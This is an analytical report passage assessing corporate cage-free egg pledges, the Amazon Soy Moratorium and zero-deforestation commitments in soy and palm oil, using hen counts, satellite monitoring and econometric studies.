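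Such pressure has worked before, at least for a time. After Marriott and Hilton fell short of earlier pledges, The Humane League campaigned against them and both agreed to wider pledges on tighter timetables, according to *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges* (Bollard, 2019). But Marriott later weakened its new pledge by removing the promise to reach 100%, and campaigners had to start again. In 2025, cage-free eggs made up about 91% of Marriott's egg spending at the American hotels it manages, compared with 59% in Greater China.

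Punishing missed deadlines could make companies promise less. Šimčikas feared that too much bad press would lead companies to choose easier deadlines, and that lawsuits over broken pledges would deter others from pledging. The lists of offenders add to this risk because a company that has never made a pledge can't appear on them. In *Tell Corporate Execs*, The Humane League accuses Unilever and five other companies of "walking away", although Unilever buys a larger share of cage-free eggs than many companies that made no promise.

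Radisson's reluctance to set new public targets fits this worry, but the company may simply doubt that it can find enough cage-free eggs. Companies kept making cage-free pledges while the campaigns went on, which is some evidence against the worry. But the campaigns produce many of these pledges, so we can't tell from this how many companies they deterred.

Šimčikas concluded that more pressure was worth the risk, partly because the companies it deterred from pledging might not have taken a pledge seriously. Šimčikas also thought it was important to act early, because if many companies broke their pledges at once in 2025, each would get less of the blame. A long "Hall of Shame" spreads blame in the same way, which may be one reason the campaigners also single out individual executives.

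### Counting the hens

The number of cage-free hens is a check on the pledges that doesn't depend on what grocers and restaurants report. In early 2019, Šimčikas estimated that meeting every American pledge would take about 223 million cage-free hens by 2025, or about 72% of the flock. The country had about 57 million at the time.

| Date | Cage-free hens (millions) | Share of US flock |
|---|---|---|
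| End of 2014 | 33.2 | 10.5% |
| End of 2018 | 59.9 | 17.8% |
| End of 2021 | 111.1 | 33.6% |
| End of 2024 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
| End of 2025 | 140.5 | 45.8% |
| March 2026 | 146.4 | 46.4% |
| July 2026 | 148.8 | about 48% |
| *Needed by the end of 2025 (2019 estimate)* | *223* | *72%* |

The figures up to March 2026 come from the USDA's weekly report. The July count comes from the department's monthly cage-free report, USDA (2026). The July percentage is that count divided by the 312 million table-egg hens in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The Iowa Egg Council, an industry body, also put the share at about 48% in May 2026 in its *Egg Industry Statistics*.

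At the end of 2025 the country was therefore about 82 million cage-free hens short of the estimate. Since early 2019, farmers had added about half of the additional hens that the pledges required. The shortfall was large, but the cage-free flock had still more than quadrupled since 2014.

The USDA's count is less precise than its decimals suggest. Bollard, also writing in 2019, put the number of hens behind the pledges at more than 240 million, which would make the shortfall larger. Some manufacturers have since reduced the number of hens they need by taking eggs out of their recipes. A company that replaces its last caged eggs with a plant ingredient keeps its pledge without adding any cage-free hens. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) reports that Conagra and PepsiCo have both cited removing eggs as a step towards their goals.

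Grocers are a major reason the cage-free flock has grown slowly despite high fulfilment rates for earlier pledges. In 2019, Bollard reported a USDA estimate that retailers account for 81% of the eggs covered by American pledges. If Walmart and Kroger miss their goals, the flock will be much smaller than the pledges require, even if hundreds of restaurant chains meet theirs.

Bird flu also makes the percentage misleading. In the first three months of 2026, farmers lost 15.2 million laying hens to the disease, 85% of them in cages. Without replacements, those losses alone would have raised the cage-free share from 45.8% to about 47.5% while reducing the number of cage-free hens by 2.2 million. The number of cage-free hens is therefore a better measure of progress than their share, particularly over short periods.

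### How much was due to state laws?

Some of those hens would have been cage-free without any pledge. Bollard calculated in August 2019 that new laws in California, Massachusetts, Washington and Oregon would require another 46 million cage-free hens by 2024. The cage-free flock grew by about 73 million, from 67 million at the time of his calculation to about 140 million at the end of 2025. The four laws could account for roughly three-fifths of that growth. Their share may be somewhat lower, because the 46 million includes young hens that don't yet lay, while the flock count doesn't. But other states, such as Michigan, have also passed laws, which could raise the total share due to legislation.

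Companies' own figures combine the effects of pledges and state laws. Bollard and Buckland estimate that seven companies behind on their pledges, including Walmart, Kroger and Target, were still at least 25% cage-free in 2025. They say this may be mainly due to laws in seven states against selling caged eggs.

States have delayed their laws too. In 2025 Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days, and Arizona postponed its own by seven years. No one can cleanly separate the effect of laws from that of pledges, because each may have helped the other. A farmer has less reason to oppose a ban if a large customer has already promised to buy cage-free eggs, and a company facing bans in several states gives up less by making a pledge.

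### A study of 44 countries

To estimate what the pledges themselves caused, Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, compared countries over time. Working at Rethink Priorities, they collected yearly data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. Their basic model is:

cage-free share = a + b × pledges + c × cage law + d × birds killed by flu + year effect + country effect + error

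"Pledges" is the total number of cage-free pledges companies had made for that country by that year, and "cage law" is 1 if a law against some or all cages was in force and 0 if not. The year effect removes changes that affected every country at once. The model also includes each country's average for each variable, to account for lasting differences between countries, such as Swiss shoppers caring more about hens. The number b then reflects what happened within a country as its pledges accumulated. The preferred version of the model uses a curve instead of a straight line, so it can't predict a share below 0% or above 100%.

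They also considered whether companies were making pledges because farms were already going cage-free. They tested for this using the number of pressure campaigns in each country, reasoning that campaigns push food companies to make pledges but don't act directly on farms. They found no significant evidence of this effect.

Each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.06). In Canada, where companies made 16 new pledges in 2017, that would come to 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

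Multiplying that figure by the number of pledges in a large country would be misleading. The highest total in the data is 416 pledges, presumably in the United States. At 0.035 points each, they would have raised the cage-free share by 14.6 points, but the American share rose by only 7.3 points between the end of 2014 and the end of 2018, when companies made most of those pledges. One pledge probably matters less in a country with hundreds of companies and more than 300 million hens. An earlier estimate by Karolina Sarek, which Mendez and Peacock cite, credited pledges with 2.1 to 10 points of the American increase from 2005 to 2018.

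The result also depends on the choice of model. In the two simpler, straight-line versions, the effect of a pledge falls to 0.014 points and is no longer statistically significant. A cage law raises the share by 5.2 points in those versions, but by almost nothing in the version Mendez and Peacock prefer. The models therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether pledges or laws did more. Mendez and Peacock give sound reasons for their preference, since a share can't follow a straight line forever and their preferred version fits the pattern of the data better, but they place only "moderate confidence" in their findings.

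Some of the limits come from missing data. Few countries publish the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs, so the model leaves it out, even though a high price for cage-free eggs could have encouraged farmers to convert without any pledge. Mendez and Peacock also could not weight companies by how many eggs they buy, so a pledge from Costco counts the same as one from a small restaurant chain. The list of pledges comes from Chicken Watch, and the campaign groups submit entries to it themselves.

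The data also stop in 2018, before most of the pledges' deadlines. Farmers need years to build barns, so the effect of the pledges may have grown later. The U.S. cage-free flock more than doubled between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025. Most of the state bans on selling caged eggs took effect in those same years, so the effects of the pledges and the bans would be even harder to separate in a newer study.

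## The Amazon Soy Moratorium: a pledge checked by satellite

In July 2006, soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon promised not to buy soy from newly cleared land. This pledge, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, lasted until the traders left it in January 2026. Others could check it more directly than the pledges EggTrack follows, because satellite images show both the cleared forest and the crop that replaces it, while EggTrack depends on percentages that companies choose to publish. The moratorium was an early zero-deforestation commitment, meaning a pledge not to buy goods grown on land cleared of forest after a stated cut-off date.

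The Amazon Soy Moratorium, like many egg pledges, followed a campaign. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked soy for Europe's chickens to Amazon clearing, and consumer brands demanded that soy traders act. Two months later two Brazilian trade associations, Abiove for vegetable oil and Anec for grain exports, announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. Their members handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The parties kept renewing the moratorium and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

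The moratorium's first cut-off date was 24 July 2006. In 2012 Brazil revised its Forest Code, the law on how much forest landowners must keep, and used 22 July 2008 as a dividing line. The moratorium adopted that date from the 2014/15 harvest, so soy grown on forest land cleared between the two dates became acceptable. This weakened the pledge slightly but brought it into line with the law. Some now propose moving the date to 2020 to match the European Union's deforestation rules. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could lead farmers to expect further amnesties.

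### From satellite image to blocked farm

A Soy Working Group ran the pact. Its members included the traders, the environment ministry, the bank Banco do Brasil and campaign groups such as Greenpeace and WWF, according to Agrosatélite's *Soy Moratorium* (2016). The group's checking manual, *Monitoramento da Moratória da Soja por imagens de satélites* (2022), sets out most of the process:

1. **Finding cleared land.** INPE, Brazil's national space research institute, maps Amazon clearing every year in a government programme called PRODES. Its analysts mark each newly cleared area of at least 6.25 hectares.
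2. **Finding soy on it.** Agrosatélite, a mapping company, mapped the soy fields and laid that map over INPE's. Analysts then inspected each clearing of 25 hectares or more on up to 20 satellite images, and used older images to confirm that the forest fell after the cut-off. INPE audited the results independently.
3. **Naming the farm.** The working group matched the fields to farms and owners, using the government's Rural Environmental Registry, and put the offending farms on a list.
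4. **Blocking the supplier.** Traders had to check the list and refuse to buy from or finance any farm on it. The block covered all the soy grown on the property, including soy from fields cleared long before.
5. **Auditing the traders.** Independent auditors examined the traders' purchases every year. Imaflora, a Brazilian conservation and agriculture group, coordinated these audits, and the working group reviewed the results.

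Farmers could appeal. Some plant rice for a year or two after clearing land, and an analyst could mistake the rice for soy. In other cases, the forest had been cleared before 2008, grown back and been cleared again. According to the manual, most appeals failed because analysts had already checked the crop and the date.

Public money funded the most expensive groundwork. The government ran PRODES and the farm registry, and the main satellite images were free. The working group commissioned the soy maps, and Abiove made the 2020/21 map with Agrosatélite. The manual doesn't specify who paid Agrosatélite or the auditors. If the traders did, they were funding checks on their own suppliers and purchases. They would still have found it hard to bias the mapping, because INPE reviewed it and the working group published tables of the individual plots, which outsiders could compare with the free images.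 The purchase audits were harder for outsiders to repeat because they relied on company records.

### How much soy broke the rule

In the 2020/21 season, farmers grew 147,112 hectares of soy on land cleared after the cut-off, or 2.5% of the Amazon crop, according to the Grupo de Trabalho da Soja's monitoring report, *Moratória da Soja* (2024). This figure measures what farmers planted, and only the purchase audits checked whether traders kept their pledge not to buy it. A trader that refused every listed farm kept its pledge even if the area of soy on this land grew, because buyers outside the pact could take the crop.

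The area of Amazon soy planted on forbidden land grew by 70% in two years, to about 250,000 hectares in 2022/23. That total is an estimate based on the 190,922 hectares that Abiove's *Ocorrência de ASVs em áreas da Moratória da Soja 2023* (2025) reports for the state of Mato Grosso, which made up 76.4% of the Amazon total. Some increase was to be expected, since land cleared after 2008 stays forbidden and more is cleared every year.

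The monitoring also left out some cleared land. In 2021/22 it covered 116 municipalities that grew 98% of the Amazon's soy. Those municipalities had lost 3.89 million hectares of forest since the cut-off, but the analysts checked only 2.51 million of those hectares for soy. The rest lay in small clearings or in places outside the pact's scope, such as indigenous land, conservation areas and land-reform settlements.

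A larger gap was in the rule itself, which let farmers clear forest for cattle or maize and still sell soy to the traders if the soy grew on older fields. Between 2009 and 2019 the municipality of Gaúcha do Norte lost more than 80 square kilometres of forest in this way, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022). Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in such clearing compared with soy farms in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna where the pact didn't apply, so the pact doesn't seem to have pushed farmers into it.

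### 35%, 69% and 1.6%

Before the moratorium, farmers planted about 30% of new Amazon soy on freshly cleared forest. Afterwards the share fell to about 1%, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). This shows that soy largely stopped replacing forest directly, but not how much forest the moratorium saved, because farmers could have planted soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new forest for their cattle. Three other figures do concern total clearing, and they seem to conflict because each measures something different.

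| Figure | Clearing measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 69% less | All clearing in the monitored municipalities, 2009–2022 | Probably the average for 2002–2008 |
| 35% less | Clearing on soy-suitable land along the Amazon's farming frontier, 2006–2016 | An estimate of clearing without the pact |
| 1.6% less | Clearing in the whole Brazilian Amazon, 2006–2015 | An estimate of clearing without the traders' pledges |

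The 69% figure comes from Imaflora. Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* describes it as a decline "between 2009 and 2022", but it fits much better as a comparison of averages. Clearing almost certainly did not fall by that much between those two years, because 2019 and 2020 were the worst years since the cut-off in the monitored municipalities. Clearing there averaged 10,503 square kilometres a year in 2002–2008 and 2,641 in 2009–2020, a fall of 75%. The next year's report, which adds data for 2021 and covers slightly more municipalities, gives a fall of 72%. One more year of heavy clearing could easily bring that to 69%.

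DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) reports that clearing fell by around 70% as a result of the pact, but a before-and-after comparison can't support that claim because it includes the effects of everything else that changed. Clearing had already been falling since 2004, when the government launched a plan against deforestation with closer monitoring and tougher enforcement.

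Heilmayr and colleagues produced the 35%, which Rausch and colleagues repeated in the journal Science in July 2026. To separate the pact from government policy, they used the fact that it applied only to soy and only in the Amazon. They sampled points on a two-kilometre grid and calculated:

effect = (change on soy-suitable land in the Amazon − change on soy-suitable land in the Cerrado) − (change on other land in the Amazon − change on other land in the Cerrado)

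On Amazon land suitable for soy, the share of forest cleared each year fell from 3.2% before the pact to 1.1% after it. On similar land in the nearby Cerrado it fell from 2.7% to about 1.3%, a drop about 0.7 percentage points smaller. Stricter policing of the Amazon as a whole could explain some of that difference, so the estimate also subtracts the corresponding difference on land where soy doesn't grow well. With further controls, the pact's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.66 percentage points a year (95% confidence interval: 0.34 to 0.98). Over the decade that comes to 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000, or 35% less clearing than without the pact. The pact accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on this land.

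The same model provides some evidence that the checking mattered. In Mato Grosso and the neighbouring state of Pará, clearing fell by 1.53 points a year where the working group monitored the land and the farm was on the government registry. The pact had no significant effect on unregistered farms outside the monitored area, although the traders' promise nominally covered the whole Amazon. Registration outside the monitored area had no significant effect either. The comparison is imperfect because the group monitored the places with the most soy, and farmers who sold to the traders had more reason to register. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if the promise alone protected the forest.

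The 1.6% comes from a 2022 study by Gollnow, Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett, who traced traders' soy back to its source. The University of Cambridge publicised the result as a reduction of "just 1.6%", equal to 2,300 square kilometres. The figure is lower than 35% partly because it refers to the entire Brazilian Amazon, including huge areas where nobody would grow soy. If 2,300 square kilometres is 1.6% of the total, the total is about 144,000, and the 18,000 square kilometres that Heilmayr and colleagues estimate would be about 12% of that total.

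The estimates still disagree, since 18,000 is nearly eight times 2,300, and even 9,000, the low end of the larger estimate, is almost four times as much. One likely reason is that Heilmayr and colleagues count all clearing on soy-suitable land, whoever did it. The pact made newly cleared land less valuable to ranchers and speculators who might have hoped to sell it to a soy farmer later, and a study that tracks only soy could miss this effect. But the broader method is also more likely to include the effects of other influences that happened to protect soy-suitable land in the Amazon. The pact clearly reduced clearing, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

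Neither result shows whether some clearing moved elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that it moved to the nearby Cerrado, but their method can't rule out effects farther away.

### How the traders left

The pact ended because a state government made membership expensive. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law in 2024 that removed tax benefits from companies in agreements stricter than Brazilian law. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Lucas Beber, president of the state's soy growers' association, cited state estimates that put the benefits at about 4 billion reais (US$744 million) a year. UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil's soy sustainability agreement threatened by antitrust investigation* gives 4.7 billion reais for the whole period from 2019 to 2024, about a fifth as much per year. Even the smaller sum was apparently enough to end the pact. Rondônia, Tocantins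 and Maranhão passed similar laws.

On 5 January the state's governor announced that Abiove and major traders were leaving the moratorium. That day Abiove and about two-thirds of the participating companies no longer appeared on the pact's website, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that the site listed no companies by July. Abiove said each company would now meet its own conservation commitments.

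Unlike the egg companies that quietly deleted a deadline or stopped publishing figures, the traders left publicly. The pact had a public list of members, a common rule and campaigners inside the working group, so anyone could see what had ended and when. The tax law also made leaving quietly pointless, because a company had to show the state that it had left. The growers' association set up its own monitoring to catch companies that stayed in the pact through "disguised conduct", according to Tridge's *Soybean moratorium* (2026).

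None of this kept the traders in the pact. Satellites and audits could expose a trader that bought forbidden soy while claiming to honour the pact, but one that openly withdrew had no pledge left to break and faced only the anger of customers and campaigners. Fourteen European buyers, including the supermarket chains Lidl and Aldi, said they would stop buying soy that wasn't fully traceable. But China buys most of Brazil's soy exports, and Beber put Europe's share at less than 14%.

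Opponents had also tried to stop the monitoring itself. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered the working group to stop auditing and publishing reports and to take its documents offline, according to Swissinfo. The Supreme Court suspended the order. If the order had stood, the traders could have stayed in a pact that nobody was checking, which would have been harder for outsiders to judge than an open exit.

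Dialogue Earth reports that the court referred the tax and competition disputes to mediation in March 2026. On 12 August, the court found the pact constitutional but also upheld the state laws that deny tax benefits to companies that joined it, according to *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. The Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any future agreement with the same restrictions.

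### The farmers' objections

Growers complained mainly that the pact was stricter than the law. Under the Forest Code, a landowner in the Amazon must generally keep 80% of the property as forest and may clear the other 20%. Under the pact, a farmer who planted soy on a legally cleared field lost almost every large buyer for the farm's entire crop. Growers also argued that the traders had meant the pact to last only until Brazil had a suitable law, and that the 2012 Forest Code was that law.

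Rausch and colleagues reply that few soy farmers gave up much under the pact. Most clearing after 2008 was illegal anyway. Ending the pact opens up only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land suited to soy, much of it on properties that don't grow soy. Owners of existing soy farms could still legally clear about 60,000 hectares of forest, equivalent to less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area. Those farms already had 1.7 million hectares of older cleared land where they could expand.

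These figures deserve some caution because two of the paper's six authors work for Greenpeace and WWF, WWF helped fund the research, and both groups took part in the court case to defend the pact. On the danger to forests, the paper also gives a much larger figure of 9.1 million hectares, the area of soy-suitable private forest that owners could legally clear. Both figures can be right, because most of that forest isn't on soy farms. Together they suggest the pact restricted current soy farmers little but limited what many other landowners could do with their land. Aprosoja Brasil, the national growers' association, calls this a loss of legal rights without compensation.

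A few farms can also lose much more than the average. In Mato Grosso's part of the Amazon, 2,168 of 32,928 soy properties, about 7%, broke the pact's rule in 2022/23. The objection that the pact was stricter than the law is strongest for those of the 2,168 that had cleared their land legally.

The second objection was that the traders had acted as a cartel. Competitors that together bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy had agreed on whom they would refuse to buy from. Rausch and colleagues compared the prices that farmers received in areas under the pact with those in nearby areas outside it and found no systematic difference. Tiago Reis of WWF, a co-author, said this "disproves the cartel accusation", according to Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*. The finding is good evidence against price-fixing, but CADE's concern was that competitors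 had jointly set conditions for buying soy, which they plainly had. Price data can't settle the legal question of whether competition law should forbid such an agreement when its aim is to protect forests.

The complaint targeted the coordination among buyers that made the pact effective. Because nearly every buyer followed the same rule and used the same list, monitoring was cheap and a blocked farmer had few other customers. If each trader had kept its own list, the cartel charge would have been weaker, but farmers could have sold forbidden soy to whichever trader checked least.

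### Clearing after the pact

Rausch and colleagues forecast that ending the pact will lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing by about 2035, give or take 670,000. That equals about 17% of the forest the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. The forecast relies on the 2020 estimate of the pact's effect, so the extra clearing could be far less if the smaller 2022 estimate is more accurate. But the forecast also leaves out the region's growing biofuel industry, which could raise demand for soy.

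Aprosoja Brasil answered that clearing was going down. Government alerts of Amazon deforestation fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, and those for the first half of 2026 were the lowest for that period in a decade. This decline doesn't refute the forecast, which compares clearing without the pact to clearing with it. Government enforcement can reduce total clearing, yet the total can still be higher than it would have been with the pact. André Lima, the environment ministry official in charge of deforestation control, expected roughly that, with legal clearing increasing as the soy market grows and total clearing continuing to fall, but more slowly. Five of the ten months also came before the traders left, and farmers need time to turn forest into soy fields.

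The law still forbids traders to buy soy from illegally cleared land, but it's a weaker deterrent than the pact. A landowner who breaks the Forest Code can later come into compliance and sell soy again, while the pact permanently excluded soy from land cleared after July 2008. Federal prosecutors run another scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, so far only in Pará. Under it, each company monitors its own purchases and hires auditors to check a sample. Rausch and colleagues expect this to be less consistent than the pact's single system. They would prefer a public list of farms with no clearing since 2008, which a 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to publish.

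INPE's yearly maps of cleared land don't depend on the traders, so after a few more seasons researchers could again compare soy-suitable land with other land, this time to see whether clearing on soy-suitable land rises relative to the rest. To link that clearing to soy and to particular farms, someone would also have to keep making the soy maps that the working group used to commission.

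## Company zero-deforestation pledges: kept, moved or without effect

When the soy traders left the moratorium, Abiove said each company would meet its own commitments instead. Those are harder to check than the moratorium was, because an outsider first has to work out where each company's soy came from. A satellite image can show that a forest became a soy field, but not who bought the soy. Traders mix beans from many farms in silos and ships, and their contracts with farmers aren't public.

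### Tracing a shipment back to the land

Researchers can do this without the company's help, as zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues showed in *Using supply chain data to monitor zero deforestation commitments* (2020). They followed Brazil's soy exports from 2006 to 2017 with data from Trase, a research project that maps trade in farm goods. The method has five steps:

1. Customs declarations and shipping documents give the owner, volume, port and destination of each shipment.
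2. Tax records, ownership registries and export permits link the shipment to a silo or processing plant in a particular municipality.
3. If the soy was only stored or processed there, a computer model assigns it to the municipalities that could have grown it, keeping transport distances as short as possible.
4. Satellite maps show how much of each municipality's soy grows on land cleared in the previous five years.
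5. The researchers divide that area among the traders according to how much of the municipality's soy each one exports.

They chose five years because farmers usually plant rice or pasture on cleared land before they plant soy. A trader's "deforestation risk" is the sum, over all the municipalities it buys from, of:

recently cleared land under soy × (trader's exports from the municipality ÷ all soy grown there)

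Suppose a municipality grows 200,000 tons of soy, and 1,000 hectares of its soy fields are recently cleared land. A trader that exports 50,000 tons from there is assigned a quarter of the cleared land, 250 hectares, or 5 hectares per thousand tons. Every other trader in the municipality is assigned the same rate, even one that refuses to buy from the farms that cleared the land.

The method therefore measures how much clearing happens where a company buys, and can't prove that the company broke its pledge. zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out that about half to two-thirds of the soy came from municipalities with no more than three buyers, which limits the error. They also argue that a pledge saves no forest if the farms one trader turns away sell to another, and that a farm-by-farm check would miss this. That is a good reason to use municipal figures to judge a pledge's effect, but they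 set a hard standard for a company that promised only to keep its own purchases free of deforestation.

Researchers found ten pledges covering Brazilian soy. Four were joint pledges, including the Amazon Soy Moratorium, and six came from single companies. The moratorium covered most soy exports from the Amazon. In the Cerrado, where most of the clearing for soy took place, companies with pledges handled 46.5% of soy exports in 2017, up from none in 2013.

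This growth in coverage brought no visible progress in the Cerrado. Cargill, a large American trader, promised in 2014 to halve deforestation in its supply chain by 2020, but the clearing linked to its soy kept fluctuating around the market average. Two other large traders, Bunge and ADM, made pledges in 2015 and didn't clearly improve either. The data stop in 2017, so these companies had only two or three years to act. The other three companies had made their pledges too recently to judge.

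A company's deforestation figure depended more on where it had built silos, ports and crushing plants than on its buying policy. Bunge, Cargill and ADM operated in Matopiba, the part of the Cerrado where farmers were clearing the most land for soy. Louis Dreyfus and the Brazilian trader Amaggi bought mainly in older farming areas and had low figures. But in 2009 the two had set up a joint venture, ALZ Grãos, to buy soy in Matopiba. Including its purchases raises Amaggi's 2017 figure about fivefold and Louis Dreyfus's about tenfold. A verifier would need to know whether the two companies' pledges cover the joint venture.

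### Goods that arrive through intermediaries

Traders often don't know which farms their goods came from. A purchase is direct if the trader buys from the farm that produced the goods, and indirect if a cooperative, a broker or another farm comes in between. Zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues found in *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (2022) that the indirect share varies widely. They examined the traders behind the top 60% of exports in four trades, and gave figures for those whose purchases they could mostly classify as direct or indirect.

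| Trade | Share each trader bought indirectly |
|---|---|
| South American soy | 12–42% |
| Indonesian palm oil | 15–90% |
| Live cattle from Brazil | 94–99% |
| Cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire | 100% |

A pledge can fail when a company checks only its direct suppliers, as the cattle trade in Brazil shows. A calf may be born on one ranch, reared on a second and fattened on a third, and the meatpacker buys only from the last. The median direct supplier of Minerva, a large Brazilian meat company, bought cattle from 20 other properties. In 2009 Minerva and other meatpackers promised to end deforestation in their Amazon supply chains, and they began checking their direct suppliers. Those ranches cleared less forest, but ranchers commonly passed cattle from offending farms through compliant ones, and the promises had little effect on total clearing. Minerva and its competitors didn't announce checks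 on indirect suppliers until 2020.

Clearing is often worse among the indirect suppliers that companies don't check. A study of beef exports from the states of Mato Grosso and Pará, cited by zu Ermgassen and colleagues, linked 12% of them to potentially illegal clearing when it considered only direct suppliers, and 48% when it included indirect ones.

Some companies exclude indirect suppliers from their pledges. In 2022 the sustainable buying policy of the Chinese trader COFCO covered only direct suppliers. Other companies include indirect suppliers but can't trace all of them. Amaggi reported that it could trace all its direct soy purchases to a farm, but only 22% of its indirect ones. Even under the moratorium, only 45% of traders wrote its cut-off date into their contracts for soy from indirect suppliers.

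Cargill fills part of this gap with estimates. In 2024 it bought 42% of its Brazilian soy indirectly, through intermediaries, according to Cargill's *Impact Report 2025* (2025). If less than 1% of a municipality's soy grew on land cleared in the previous five years, Cargill counts all the indirect soy collected there as deforestation-free. Elsewhere it uses the supplier's own records or, if there are none, the average for farms within 50 kilometres.

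This is reasonable only if indirect soy resembles the rest of the area's soy, and there is reason to doubt that it does. In 2024 Cargill blocked 4,537 Brazilian farms for reasons ranging from illegal clearing to slave labour. A blocked farmer can still try to sell to a cooperative or broker that doesn't check. Cargill looks for such rerouting, and examined another 3,229 operations with ties to blocked farms, but it describes these checks as a control on its direct supply. Its published result for Brazil, 99.29% free of deforestation and other land conversion, is therefore less certain than its precision implies.

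Palm oil has a similar problem because the fruit spoils unless a mill processes it within 48 hours, and mills take fruit from many growers. Campaigners accuse subsidiaries of First Borneo Group of clearing forest in Indonesian Borneo. Satellites detected more than 3,600 hectares of forest loss there between 2023 and 2025, according to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026). The group has no mills in some of the areas where it is expanding, so fruit grown there would have to go to other companies' mills, which may supply buyers that have made pledges. Danone, a food company with a pledge, says it can trace 98% of its palm oil to plantations and publishes their coordinates, which outsiders can compare with satellite images.

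### Palm oil: pledges kept, with no measurable additional effect

Palm oil companies publish more about their suppliers than most soy traders do, and many name the mills they buy from. These reports let researchers study whether companies kept their pledges and whether the pledges changed anything. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, combined company reports with satellite data on 2,644 plantations. The supply chain also included 1,222 mills, 190 company groups that owned mills and 32 that owned refineries.

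Researchers could link 56% of the plantations to a mill. They sorted the plantations first by whether the mill's owner had promised zero deforestation across all its suppliers, then by whether the refiners that were the mill's main buyers had made that promise. The two methods put only 48% of plantations in the same category. Ownership is the more reliable guide because it rarely changes, while a link between a refiner and a mill had only a 47% chance of lasting into the next year.

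The main comparison uses the 492 plantations that had a clear link to a mill owner and met the study's other criteria, such as having some forest in 2000. It covers clearing for industrial palm plantations.

| Forest cleared per year, as a share of what remained | Mill owner with a pledge (328 plantations) | Mill owner without a pledge (164 plantations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012, before the pledges took effect | 7.10% | 7.12% |
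| 2018–2020, with the pledges in full effect | 0.48% | 0.62% |
| Change, in percentage points | −6.63 | −6.50 |

On average, companies kept their pledges. Clearing on the plantations linked to them fell to about 0.5% a year, but still totaled about 7,000 hectares over the three years. On about 3% of these plantations, clearing exceeded 1% a year. Some of that clearing may have been allowed, because many pledges protect only peatland and forests that are rich in carbon or wildlife, and the satellite data don't distinguish these from other forest.

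But clearing fell almost as much where the mill owner had made no pledge. It fell by 6.63 percentage points with a pledge and 6.50 without one, or about 93% and 91% in relative terms. The estimated effect of the pledges is the difference between the two percentage-point falls, a reduction of 0.12 points a year after rounding, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* (Tasoff, 2026) reports the falls as 6.63% and 6.50%, which makes them sound smaller than they were.

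A company with a pledge could truthfully report that clearing by its suppliers had fallen by more than 90%. But clearing also fell on plantations without a pledge, which suggests that most of the decline would have happened anyway.

The pledges may still have had some effect. The standard error is 0.67 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1.4 points to an increase of about 1.2. If the true effect were a 1.4-point reduction, plantations with a pledge would have cleared about 1.9% a year without it, four times what they actually cleared. The study is good evidence that pledges didn't cause most of the fall, but it can't rule out a useful effect on the clearing that remained.

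Stigler and colleagues suggest three reasons why clearing fell in both groups. Most of the forest was already gone by 2012, when it covered only 11% of the area of plantations with a pledge and 10% of the area of those without one. Palm oil prices were much lower in 2018–2020 than in the earlier period, so new planting was less profitable. The government had also restricted new plantation permits and banned clearing on deep peat, although researchers and campaigners question how well these rules worked.

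The comparison could also understate the pledges' effect, because the pledges may have protected forest in both groups. By 2020, companies with pledges owned about 83% of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so a grower whose current buyer had no pledge might still have avoided clearing in case its next buyer had one. Stigler and colleagues tried other comparison groups that were less exposed to this influence. The credible results still showed no effect, and the results that did show a large effect came from groups whose clearing had followed different trends before the pledges.

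An earlier analysis of exports in the same years seemed more favourable. According to Trase's *Palm oil deforestation falls in Indonesia*, exporters with pledges were "consistently linked to less deforestation". The new study's results are similar when plantations are sorted by buyer. Clearing was 0.42% a year where the buyers had pledges and 1.06% where they didn't. But the first group had also cleared less before the pledges, 8.42% a year compared with 9.56%. Its rate fell by 8.0 percentage points, slightly less than the other group's 8.5, so its lower rate is not evidence that pledges reduced clearing. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because it has only 27 plantations without a pledge and the two groups' earlier trends differed.

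This study largely leaves out smallholders, who grow about a third of Indonesia's palm fruit. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (2026) covers them and reports a similar pattern. Clearing was low in villages where companies with pledges bought fruit, and about as low elsewhere. Few of the farmers knew about the pledges, so the pledges are less likely to have influenced them.

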